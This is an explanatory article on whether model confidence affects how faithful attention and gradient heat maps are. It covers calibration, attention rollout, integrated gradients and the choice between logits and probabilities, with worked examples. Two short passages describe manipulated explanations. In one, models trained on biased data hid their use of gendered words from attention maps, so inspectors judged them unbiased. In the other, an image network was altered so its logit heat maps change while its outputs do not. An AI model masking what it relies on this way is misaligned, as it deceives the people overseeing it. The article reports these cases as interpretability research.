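# Model confidence and the faithfulness of attention and gradient explanations

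## What confidence, attribution and faithfulness mean

Attention and gradient explanations are two families of methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Both produce an attribution, a list of scores meant to show how much each part of the input mattered to the prediction. For a text model, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the network processes. People usually view an attribution as a heat map, with high-scoring words in a stronger colour. An attention explanation takes its scores from attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much each token contributes to a weighted sum. A gradient explanation takes its scores from a derivative, which measures how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly.

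An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the network relied on. Researchers have disagreed for years about how often attention and gradient scores are faithful. Their faithfulness may depend on the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. An attribution for a 99% prediction might deserve more trust than one for a 55% prediction, or it might deserve less, since a nearly certain network may barely respond to any single word.

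### One sentence, two heat maps

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a paper on statistical tests for explanations, uses the film review line "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as an example. A sentiment model correctly classifies the line as positive, with probability 0.78. Two kinds of scores can be used to identify which words produced that result, and they differ here. The attention scores are highest for "gorgeous" and "seductive", while the gradient scores are highest for "a" and "movie".

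Most people would trust the attention scores here, since "a" carries no sentiment. A test on the model supports that judgment, as the words with the highest gradient scores did worse than randomly chosen words in every trial. Basu and Chakraborty list similar failures for Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The gradient scores again peaked at "a" on "tender, heartfelt drama" and on "fast, funny, enjoyable". These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The reader's sense that "a" cannot matter is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neural networks sometimes rely on words that no person would use.

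### Measuring confidence

The 0.78 comes out of a short calculation. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the film model gives "positive" a logit of 1.27 and "negative" a logit of 0. Since exp(1.27) is about 3.56 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "positive" is 3.56 / 4.56, or about 0.78. Logits of 11.27 and 10 would give the same probability, because only the difference between them matters. From here on, confidence has its usual meaning of the largest probability the model gives to any class.

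There are other candidates. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, list several that need only one run of the model. One is the logit margin, the top logit minus the runner-up. Another is entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when the classes share it equally. With two classes the choice hardly matters, since the top probability, the margin and the entropy all follow from the same logit difference and put inputs in the same order of certainty. With three classes they can come apart:

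| Class probabilities | Top probability | Logit margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

These two predictions have the same top probability. The one that splits the remaining probability evenly has the larger margin, so it is more confident by that measure. It is less confident by entropy, because the other prediction gives one class almost no probability. When predictions are sorted into confident and unconfident groups, switching measures can therefore change which group a prediction falls in.

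The margin also separates predictions whose probabilities are all close to 1. In a two-class model, a margin of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a margin of 10 gives 0.99995. These probabilities look the same on a chart, though the logits are far apart. Kalita and Singh also prove that a change to the input can alter the predicted class only if it moves the logits by a distance of at least the margin divided by √2.

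In ordinary conditions, a model's confidence reveals a fair amount about whether its prediction is right. Across 201 evaluations of image classifiers, Kalita and Singh compared the top probability with a score that takes more computation, which checks whether a prediction survives slight rotation, blur and similar changes. On clean images, the top probability was better at picking out errors in every family of models. It failed badly on images that an attacker had altered. When one clean and one attacked image were picked at random, the attacked image had the lower confidence only about 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

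A language model that generates text has no fixed list of classes. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher who wants a classification writes a prompt and reads off the probability of each label. If a label takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this penalises long labels, since every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Averaging the token probabilities instead can favour long labels too much. For example, if "Sports" is one token with probability 0.30, and "Business & Finance" is three tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.90 and 0.99, the product for the longer label is 0.18, so "Sports" scores higher. The average for the longer label is 0.70, so "Business & Finance" scores higher, mostly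 because "Finance" is so predictable after "Business &". A language model's "confidence" in a label therefore depends partly on how the label is worded.

The wording of the prompt also affects confidence and accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the same sentiment task with five prompts. With the standard prompt, its average confidence was 69% and its accuracy was 52%. With a prompt that put the review in quotation marks, average confidence fell to 57% and accuracy rose to 74%.

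### Calibration and temperature scaling

Nothing in the softmax formula makes a probability of 0.78 mean a 78% chance of being right. Calibration is the name for how well the two agree. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model should get 80 right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

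P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction has a confidence and is either right or wrong, but it cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself. A model with low confidence can still be well calibrated if its accuracy is similarly low.

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight according to its size:

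ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. For example, a model might sort 100 news articles into four topics, with its predictions grouped into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
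| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.115 (11.5%). The model's confidence is lower than its accuracy in the lowest bin and higher in the other two. These errors do not cancel because the formula uses absolute gaps.

Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins and found that most of the networks they tested had an ECE of roughly 4 to 10%, though some were far worse. A 110-layer image network reached 16.5% on a set of 100 image categories. A recurrent network had an ECE of 6.6% on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard test set in this literature. Part of the cause is training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 1, so its confidence keeps rising.

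Their remedy, temperature scaling, is very simple. Divide every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

q = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. For the film review, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.78 to 0.65, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.93. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Calibrating a model means choosing the T that best fits a separate set of labelled examples. Doing so cut the ECE of the image network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of the SST network from 6.6% to 1.8%. It made no useful difference on a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%.

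Those findings date from 2017, and later results differ somewhat. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, cites later work in which some newer image architectures, including vision transformers, combine high accuracy with good calibration. It also cites a 2019 evaluation that found models less well calibrated after temperature scaling than earlier reports had suggested. So it is unsafe to assume that a given model is overconfident or that temperature scaling has corrected its overconfidence.

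Temperature scaling also lets an experimenter change a model's confidence without changing its predictions. With three or more classes, however, a new temperature can change which of two inputs the model is more confident about. For example, two predictions in the earlier table tied at 0.50. The one with the close runner-up has a higher top probability than the other at T = 2 (0.47 against 0.41), but a lower one at T = 0.5 (0.51 against 0.67).

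### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The attention heat map for the film review looks right, which makes it plausible but does not show that it is faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because an obviously silly one would put the judge on guard.

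*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models on data with a strong gender bias and penalised them for putting attention on words such as pronouns. The models still used those words to make predictions, but the words no longer showed up in the attention maps, and people who inspected the maps concluded that the models were unbiased.

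Jacovi and Goldberg draw some rules for testing from this distinction. People should not judge faithfulness by eye, because they would have to know already how the model reasoned, and then they would not need the explanation. Tests should not compare heat maps with the words annotators marked as important either, because when a model gets an answer wrong, or gets it right for strange reasons, a faithful explanation won't match the annotations. Basu and Chakraborty later compared how well explanations matched human annotations with how well they did on a faithfulness test, using three language models on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They found no relationship, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.03.

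Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations by whether they help people. In their thought experiment, an explainer highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps would reflect how the model reached its prediction. Confident predictions are more often right than unconfident ones, at least in ordinary conditions, so this explainer would also produce sensible-looking heat maps more often for confident predictions. A finding that heat maps "make more sense" when a model is confident would therefore not show whether they are faithful.

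Heat maps give each word a separate score, which makes sense only if some words matter more than others and words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. It is a problem for phrases like "not bad", which is praise although neither word is praise by itself, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the credit between the two words.

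Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers kept treating whether a heat map can be faithful as a yes-or-no question and kept answering it with a counterexample. They thought this was unproductive. An explanation approximates a model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, and finding one such input proves very little. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but not for others, such as question answering. It might also be faithful enough in some regions of the input space, or even on individual inputs, while being unreliable overall.

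They offered this as a challenge to other researchers and did not say how to find the regions. Model confidence is an obvious thing to try because it comes with every prediction, requires no extra computation, and varies from input to input.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, in which the internal representation of each word also carries information about the others. On SST, attention scores had an average rank correlation with gradient scores of about 0.4, where 1 would be full agreement. In a simpler network that kept the words separate, it was 0.69. Shuffling the attention weights, or replacing them with drastically different ones found by search, often barely changed the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*,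 deleted attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. In every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer deletions than ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many inputs as the reverse. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights substituted afterwards belong to no real model. They also argued that attention offers "an explanation", and that finding a second one does not refute it. They successfully trained complete models to imitate the originals while attending to other words, but the substitute weights were mostly poor guides for a simple word-by-word classifier. On SST, that classifier had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 with the original weights and 0.59 with the substitutes. They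 concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Later work has mostly narrowed the question. Bibal and colleagues reported in an overview that attention tracked importance better in tasks that relate two texts, such as translation, than in classifying the sentiment of a single text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal case against attention was mistaken and that the part of the attention matrix that affects the output is explanatory. The emphasis has since moved to intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the history of the debate as a shift from visualizing attention to running causal tests.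 *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends such tests from classifiers to models that generate text, and still describes the question as contested.

### How confidence could matter

If faithfulness scores do turn out to differ between confident and unconfident predictions, there are three possible reasons, and they have very different consequences.

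A model's confidence may change the explanation. When a predicted probability is close to 1, small changes in the input barely change it, so its gradient shrinks towards zero for every token. The model computes attention weights before the final softmax, so high confidence does not directly shrink them in the same way.

Confidence may instead change the score used to judge the explanation. Most tests remove words and record how far the probability falls. Suppose that removing one word lowers the logit margin by 1 in a two-class model. A prediction at 0.78 falls to 0.57, while a prediction at 0.99 falls only to 0.97. The word has the same effect on the margin in both cases, but the drop in probability is about thirteen times larger for the less confident prediction. This may have affected the dispute over attention. The film review in Jain and Wallace's opening example had a predicted probability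 of 0.01 of being positive, so the model's confidence was 0.99, and shuffling the attention weights typically moved the output by 0.006. That is a small change in probability, but a move from 0.010 to 0.016 changes the logit margin by nearly half a unit, enough to lower a prediction at 0.78 to 0.69.

The remaining possibility is that confidence marks inputs on which the model behaves differently. Confidence may be high because a few words determine the prediction, and heat maps are good at showing short lists of decisive words. Jain and Wallace saw something like this in hospital records, though they did not link it to confidence. When their model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and they conjectured that a handful of words determined those predictions. But a long review with praise in every line would also produce high confidence, even though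 no small set of words in it would be essential.

Someone who has to decide when to trust a heat map, such as a doctor or a loan officer, needs to know which of these is at work. Testing a single explanation for faithfulness can take dozens of extra runs of the model, whereas the confidence is already on the screen. If confident predictions really do have more faithful explanations, the doctor can reasonably ignore the heat map whenever confidence falls below some threshold. If the difference comes from how faithfulness is scored, the same rule discards good explanations and lets bad ones through. If the cause is a vanishing gradient, a threshold won't help, and the software needs to compute the heat map differently.

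## Computing the explanations, and what high confidence does to them

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's position receives information from other positions through several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. The scores in attention explanations come from these operations. Gradient explanations require an additional pass backwards through the network from the output.

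### Attention methods

A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. If the matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors for all the tokens, and d is the length of a key, then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), and the head's output is AV.

This softmax works on one row at a time, so each row of A holds positive weights that sum to 1. The weight A(i, j) is the share that token j's value has in the new content of position i. The final softmax of a classifier is the same function, but it divides the total of 1 among classes rather than tokens.

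A model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer produces 144 such matrices for one sentence. To get one score per token, raw attention takes the position q from which the model reads off its answer and averages that row over all n layers and H heads:

rawⱼ = (1 / nH) Σₗ Σₕ Aₗₕ(q, j)

In a classifier such as BERT, q is usually a special summary token at the start of the text. In a language model that generates text, it is usually the last token of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty average over every layer and head but note that single layers or heads might be more informative. Other researchers use only the last layer.

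The trouble with raw attention is that positions stop standing for their own words. After a few layers, the position of "a" may mostly hold information about "gorgeous". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and in their examples the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Their method, attention rollout, traces the information back to the input words. It first averages the heads in each layer. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output (a residual connection), so rollout mixes in the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own content. Then it multiplies the layers together:

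Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I, and R = Âₙ ··· Â₂ Â₁

The score of token j is R(q, j). For example, suppose a two-layer model has three positions: the summary token, "gorgeous" and "a". In layer 1, "a" puts 0.8 of its attention on "gorgeous" and 0.2 on itself, while each of the other two positions attends only to itself. In layer 2, the summary token puts 0.8 on "a", 0.1 on "gorgeous" and 0.1 on itself.

| Method | "gorgeous" | "a" | Summary token |
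|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product of the layers, without the identity | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices ranks "gorgeous" first, because "a" had already taken in information from it. Adding the identity matrix puts "a" narrowly back in first place. Weighting attention and identity equally is a convention, and which word ranks first here depends on it. *GMAR* (2025), a paper on image transformers, writes rollout with A + I and doesn't halve the sum. This multiplies every score by 2ⁿ for n layers (4,096 for twelve) without changing the order of the tokens.

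To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also compared attention with gradients on a small sentiment model trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, where the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. So it is not unusual for the attention and gradient heat maps of a film review to disagree. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models that generate text, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first tokens collect extra attention and the scores need to be corrected for this.

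Another objection to rollout, raised in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is that it uses the matrix A but ignores the values V and the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's content between attention steps. A token with a large attention weight passes on almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention and does not claim that it follows the network's exact internal states.

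Attention times gradient brings the output back in. Let S be the score to explain, for instance the logit of the predicted class. The method multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of S with respect to that weight:

sⱼ = (1 / nH) Σₗ Σₕ Aₗₕ(q, j) × ∂S / ∂Aₗₕ(q, j)

Each product estimates how much S would fall if that weight dropped to zero. Some versions set negative products to zero, and others combine the products across layers by rollout. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) similarly uses gradients to produce attention maps that differ by class.

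### Gradient methods

A token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The derivative of S with respect to the embedding eᵢ is a vector of the same length, and there are three common ways to turn it into a score:

- Plain gradient: ‖∂S/∂eᵢ‖, the length of the derivative vector.
- Gradient times input: eᵢ · ∂S/∂eᵢ, the sum of the elementwise products.
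- Integrated gradients: (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα, where e′ is a baseline input that stands for the absence of information.

The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and gradient times input estimates contribution. Suppose S = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 2. The plain gradient ranks the first input higher (3 against 1), while gradient times input ranks the second higher (2 against 0.6). Gradient times input also has a sign, so the user must decide whether a word with a large negative score, which is evidence against the prediction, counts as important.

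Integrated gradients deals with outputs that have levelled off. Suppose S equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both simpler methods give x a score of zero, even though removing x would lower S to 0. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from 0 to 2 and multiplies the average by the change in x. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in S. In general, the scores add up to S at the input minus S at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

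In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 or 200 points, each with its own backward pass. Basu and Chakraborty left the method out for language models with seven billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. The user must also pick the baseline, which for text may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding or mask token. Every method that uses a derivative, including attention times gradient, also requires the user to choose S, usually the predicted class's logit or its probability. This choice largely determines how confidence affects the explanation.

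### Two classes

With two classes, the probability of the predicted class depends only on the logit margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), so dp/dm = p(1 − p).

Write ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to every number in the input. The chain rule then gives

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇m.

Some two-class models have a single output logit, and for them m is that logit.

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as confidence rises. The last column of the table shows the sum of the integrated gradients scores when S is the probability and the baseline has a probability of 0.5.

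| Confidence | p(1 − p) | Total of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.499 |

If a word has the same effect on the margin in two reviews, its gradient is about 24 times larger in the review with confidence 0.6 than in the one with 0.99. On a fixed colour scale, the heat map for the confident prediction would look almost blank. Averaging gradient sizes over a whole dataset to find the words a model uses most would mainly reflect its uncertain predictions. Integrated gradients has the opposite bias. Its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the review and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness, so their total is about five times as large at 0.99 as at 0.6.

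Within one input, however, p(1 − p) is the same for every token. The token with the largest margin gradient therefore also has the largest probability gradient, whether p is 0.6 or 0.99, and the same is true of gradient times input and attention times gradient. A test that removes the top 20% of tokens would remove the same ones whether S is the probability or the margin. If plain gradients on a two-class model are less faithful for confident predictions in a test that uses only the order of the tokens, the shrinking factor cannot be the reason.

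Rounding is an exception, because in the common 16-bit half-precision format any probability above about 0.9998 rounds to exactly 1. A program that computes the softmax in that format then gets 1 − p = 0, and the gradient can vanish or be wrong.

### Three or more classes

With more classes, confidence can affect the order of the tokens too. Let t be the predicted class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, start from the derivative of the softmax function,

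∂pₜ/∂zₖ = pₜ(δₜₖ − pₖ),

where δₜₖ is 1 if k is the predicted class and 0 otherwise. The chain rule gives

∇pₜ = pₜ Σₖ (δₜₖ − pₖ) ∇zₖ = pₜ (∇zₜ − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ).

The probabilities sum to 1, so ∇zₜ equals Σₖ pₖ ∇zₜ, and the expression becomes

∇pₜ = pₜ Σₖ pₖ (∇zₜ − ∇zₖ).

The probability gradient is thus a sum of comparisons between the predicted class and each rival, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. A word that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero under this gradient. The logit gradient ∇zₜ contains no such comparison.

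Suppose a topic classifier gives a news article probabilities of 0.96 for Business, 0.039 for World and 0.001 for Sports. Here are the effects of two of its words, with one number per word for simplicity:

| Word | Business logit | World logit | Sports logit | Business probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "government" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| "profit" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.069 |

The Business logit is more sensitive to "government" than to "profit", but so is the World logit, and World has most of the remaining probability. The Business probability is therefore about seven times more sensitive to "profit". If World and Sports swapped probabilities, the confidence would still be 0.96, but the order would flip, with scores of 0.105 for "government" and 0.073 for "profit".

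How far the runner-up dominates depends on how the confidence arises. One can rewrite the gradient as

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) (∇zₜ − Σₖ wₖ ∇zₖ), with wₖ = pₖ / (1 − pₜ),

where the sum now covers only the rivals. The weight wₖ is rival k's share of the probability that the predicted class leaves over. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87 and the runner-up has 88% of the rivals' weight. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.98 and the runner-up's weight to 98%. Raising only the top logit, from 4 to 8, gives an even higher confidence of 0.997, but the runner-up's weight stays at 88%. High confidence leads to dominance by the runner-up when the gaps between the rivals grow as well. In a model with a thousand classes, many weak rivals can still outweigh the runner-up together.

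The expression in the second pair of brackets is the "weighted contrast" that Wang and Wang (2022) proposed for image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?*. They argued that an explanation should show why the model chose one class over the others, because features that matter for one class often matter for its rivals too. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. For nine image networks, they nudged every pixel slightly in the direction that an explanation marked as favourable to the target class. Following the weighted contrast, or a simpler contrast with the runner-up alone, raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy, whereas following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit.

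They also kept only the image regions that favoured one class and blurred the rest. The network identified bird species, and the regions came from Grad-CAM heat maps, which use gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Before blurring, the second most likely species had on average 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Keeping the regions that favoured it raised its share to 46% when Grad-CAM used logits and to 76% when it used probabilities. The test included only images where the second species had a probability above 0.1, so every prediction had a confidence below 0.9. It did not measure whether the contrast matters as much at 0.99, where no other species has a noticeable probability.

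### Saturation before the softmax

Saturation can remain when the logit is explained, even though the logit comes before the squashing function. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed the logit of the correct class along the path from a blank image to a photograph and found that it levels off too. For one photograph, of a harvester, nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the path, and the logit then stayed almost flat. On average across 2,500 images, three networks reached 90% of the total rise after 28%, 38% and 49% of the path.

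A flat stretch can contribute heavily to the heat map even though, by completeness, its scores sum to only 10% of the total change. This is because positive and negative scores can cancel. If a flat stretch gives one pixel +5 and another −5, the sum stays the same but the heat map changes a lot. Miglani and colleagues split the path at the 90% point and compared the overall size of the scores from each part. In all three networks, the flat part contributed 1.7 to 2.5 times as much as the steep part. In Inception-v3, the most extreme of the three, the finished heat map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the flat part and 0.63 with the map from the steep part (1 means the same pattern).

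Their fix, Split IG, stops the integral at the 90% point. To compare the versions, they removed the top-ranked pixels in one test and the bottom-ranked pixels in another, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area suggests a more faithful ranking. In Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the steep part alone (Split IG), 0.249 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.157 for the flat part alone. The other two networks gave the same order. The gain over ordinary integrated gradients is modest. All three networks classify images, so the size of the problem in text models remains open.

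Other papers change the path itself. *IG2* (2024) gives a simple case in which the straight path fails. If the output is the larger of two inputs and the path starts from zero, the smaller input never affects the output along the path, so its score is zero. *IG2* uses gradients to choose a different baseline and path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) proposes another path and shows that its heat maps stay mostly inside the outline of the object in the photograph. That makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful, since a network may well be using the background.

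When S is the probability, the effect of the flat stretch depends on confidence, because the derivative at each point of the path is multiplied by p(1 − p) at that point. If a two-class prediction reaches 0.99 early and stays there, this factor is 0.0099 on the flat stretch, compared with 0.25 where the model was undecided, so the softmax removes most of the noise without a separate correction. If the prediction levels off at 0.6, the factor is at least 0.24 along the whole path, and the flat stretch counts almost in full. Miglani and colleagues make the general point that the softmax can reduce saturated gradients when the output approaches 1 and can amplify them when it levels off lower. If flat stretches are as noisy in other models as in theirs, integrated gradients on probabilities should give cleaner heat maps for confident predictions, which is the opposite of what the vanishing gradient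 suggests.

The softmax inside each attention head is another source of saturation in transformers. *GIM* (2025) describes "attention self-repair": when several tokens with large attention weights carry similar information, weakening one of them shifts attention to the others and the output barely changes. Gradients then understate the importance of everything that contributed to those weights. Related evidence comes from You et al., who used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the output score backwards through the network. On BERT models for SST and for longer film reviews, a version that treated the attention weights as constants agreed better with the effects of removing single words than a version that passed scores through the attention softmax. This saturation can occur at any level of confidence, and switching S from probability to logit does not prevent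 it.

### Logits or probabilities

Most software explains the logit. The first version of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) gives the usual reason: using the softmax output causes numerical problems because the softmax is so flat in the regions that matter. A logit gradient has no factor of p(1 − p), so a confident prediction doesn't produce a faint heat map.

Lerma and Lucas object that a logit has no meaning by itself. Adding the same amount b to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if b varies with the input. The logit gradient becomes ∇zₜ + ∇b, and ∇b can point in any direction. Two networks that make identical predictions for every input can therefore have different logit heat maps.

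*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering a network can change its logit heat maps without changing its probabilities. The paper modifies VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding up the activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by ten and adding the result to every logit. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as the original, and its probability heat maps did not change. Its logit heat maps, however, lit up the top left corner for pictures of a football, a maze and a dog. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the training loss depends only on probabilities.

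That manipulation was deliberate, so it doesn't show how large such shifts are in ordinary networks. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found that logit gradients vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random initialization. Arbitrary shifts could be part of the cause, but so could real differences between the trained networks.

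Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, though in their preliminary tests it mostly made no noticeable difference. This is because ∇ ln pₜ = ∇pₜ / pₜ, so the logarithm divides every score in a heat map by the same number, which is close to 1 at high confidence. It does not remove the factor 1 − pₜ. Only methods that add up gradients along a path, where pₜ changes from point to point, can give a different pattern.

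The log-odds of the predicted class, ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)), avoids both problems. Its gradient is ∇pₜ divided by pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is the weighted contrast. The division cancels the shrinking factor, and subtracting the rivals' gradients from that of the predicted class cancels any shift b. With two classes, the log-odds is the logit margin. A program can compute the log-odds from the logits as zₜ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), with the sum over the rivals, which avoids using a probability that has rounded to 1. Using the log-odds does not fix saturation deeper in the network.

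Another approach is to change the training. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) trained new final layers on top of existing image networks, replacing the usual loss with binary cross-entropy. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it penalises an arbitrary shift in the class scores. The resulting heat maps located objects better. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) kept the original final layers for the prediction and trained a copy with separate yes-or-no outputs for the heat map. When one network was given only the parts of bird photographs that Grad-CAM highlighted, the class score fell by 19% on average, compared with 46% without the copy. On another network, a close variant of Grad-CAM got slightly worse (from 31% to 34%). However, these heat maps explain the copy, which has its own weights and confidence, so they can be faithful to it and still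 misdescribe the layers that made the prediction.

Walter and colleagues build the competition between classes into the heat map, without changing the network. In a paper first released in March 2025 and revised in February 2026, they identify the use of logits as a main cause of unspecific heat maps. Their method computes an ordinary heat map for each of several classes and applies a softmax across the classes at every pixel. It then keeps only the pixels where the class being explained has more than an equal share, and multiplies their original scores by the class's share. Walter and colleagues report improvements of up to a factor of two, across 18 attribution methods and 7 network designs.

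The largest gains are in locating objects. In the first version of their paper, Walter and colleagues report that, in a grid of four photographs, the share of the highlighted area that fell on the right photograph rose from 25% to 83% for guided backpropagation. Tests that add the highlighted pixels back and track the network's output come closer to measuring faithfulness. On these tests, Grad-CAM's scores changed little, rising from 0.73 to 0.74 on a convolutional network and falling from 0.54 to 0.51 on an image transformer.

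The softmax in this competition compares heat-map scores, whereas the competition in the probability gradient depends on the model's class probabilities. Confidence therefore has no direct effect on the weights here, and a rival class with a probability of 0.001 can count as much as one with 0.3. Probabilities matter only if the user selects the classes by them, for instance by taking the few most likely classes and the least likely one.

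### Attention weights have no such formula

Raw attention and rollout involve no choice between logits and probabilities, because neither refers to a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit, and *AtMan* (2023) notes that rollout disregards the model's output distribution. *AtMan* adapts rollout to a language model by appending the target answer to the prompt and reading the attention from the answer's positions. The scores then depend on the answer's wording, but still not on the probability the model assigns to it.

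Changes to the final layer show that confidence and attention weights are independent. Temperature scaling changes the film-review model's confidence but not its attention weights. Swapping the two classes in the final layer changes the prediction from positive to negative without changing the confidence or the attention map. Neither the confidence nor the attention weights can be calculated from the other without the rest of the network.

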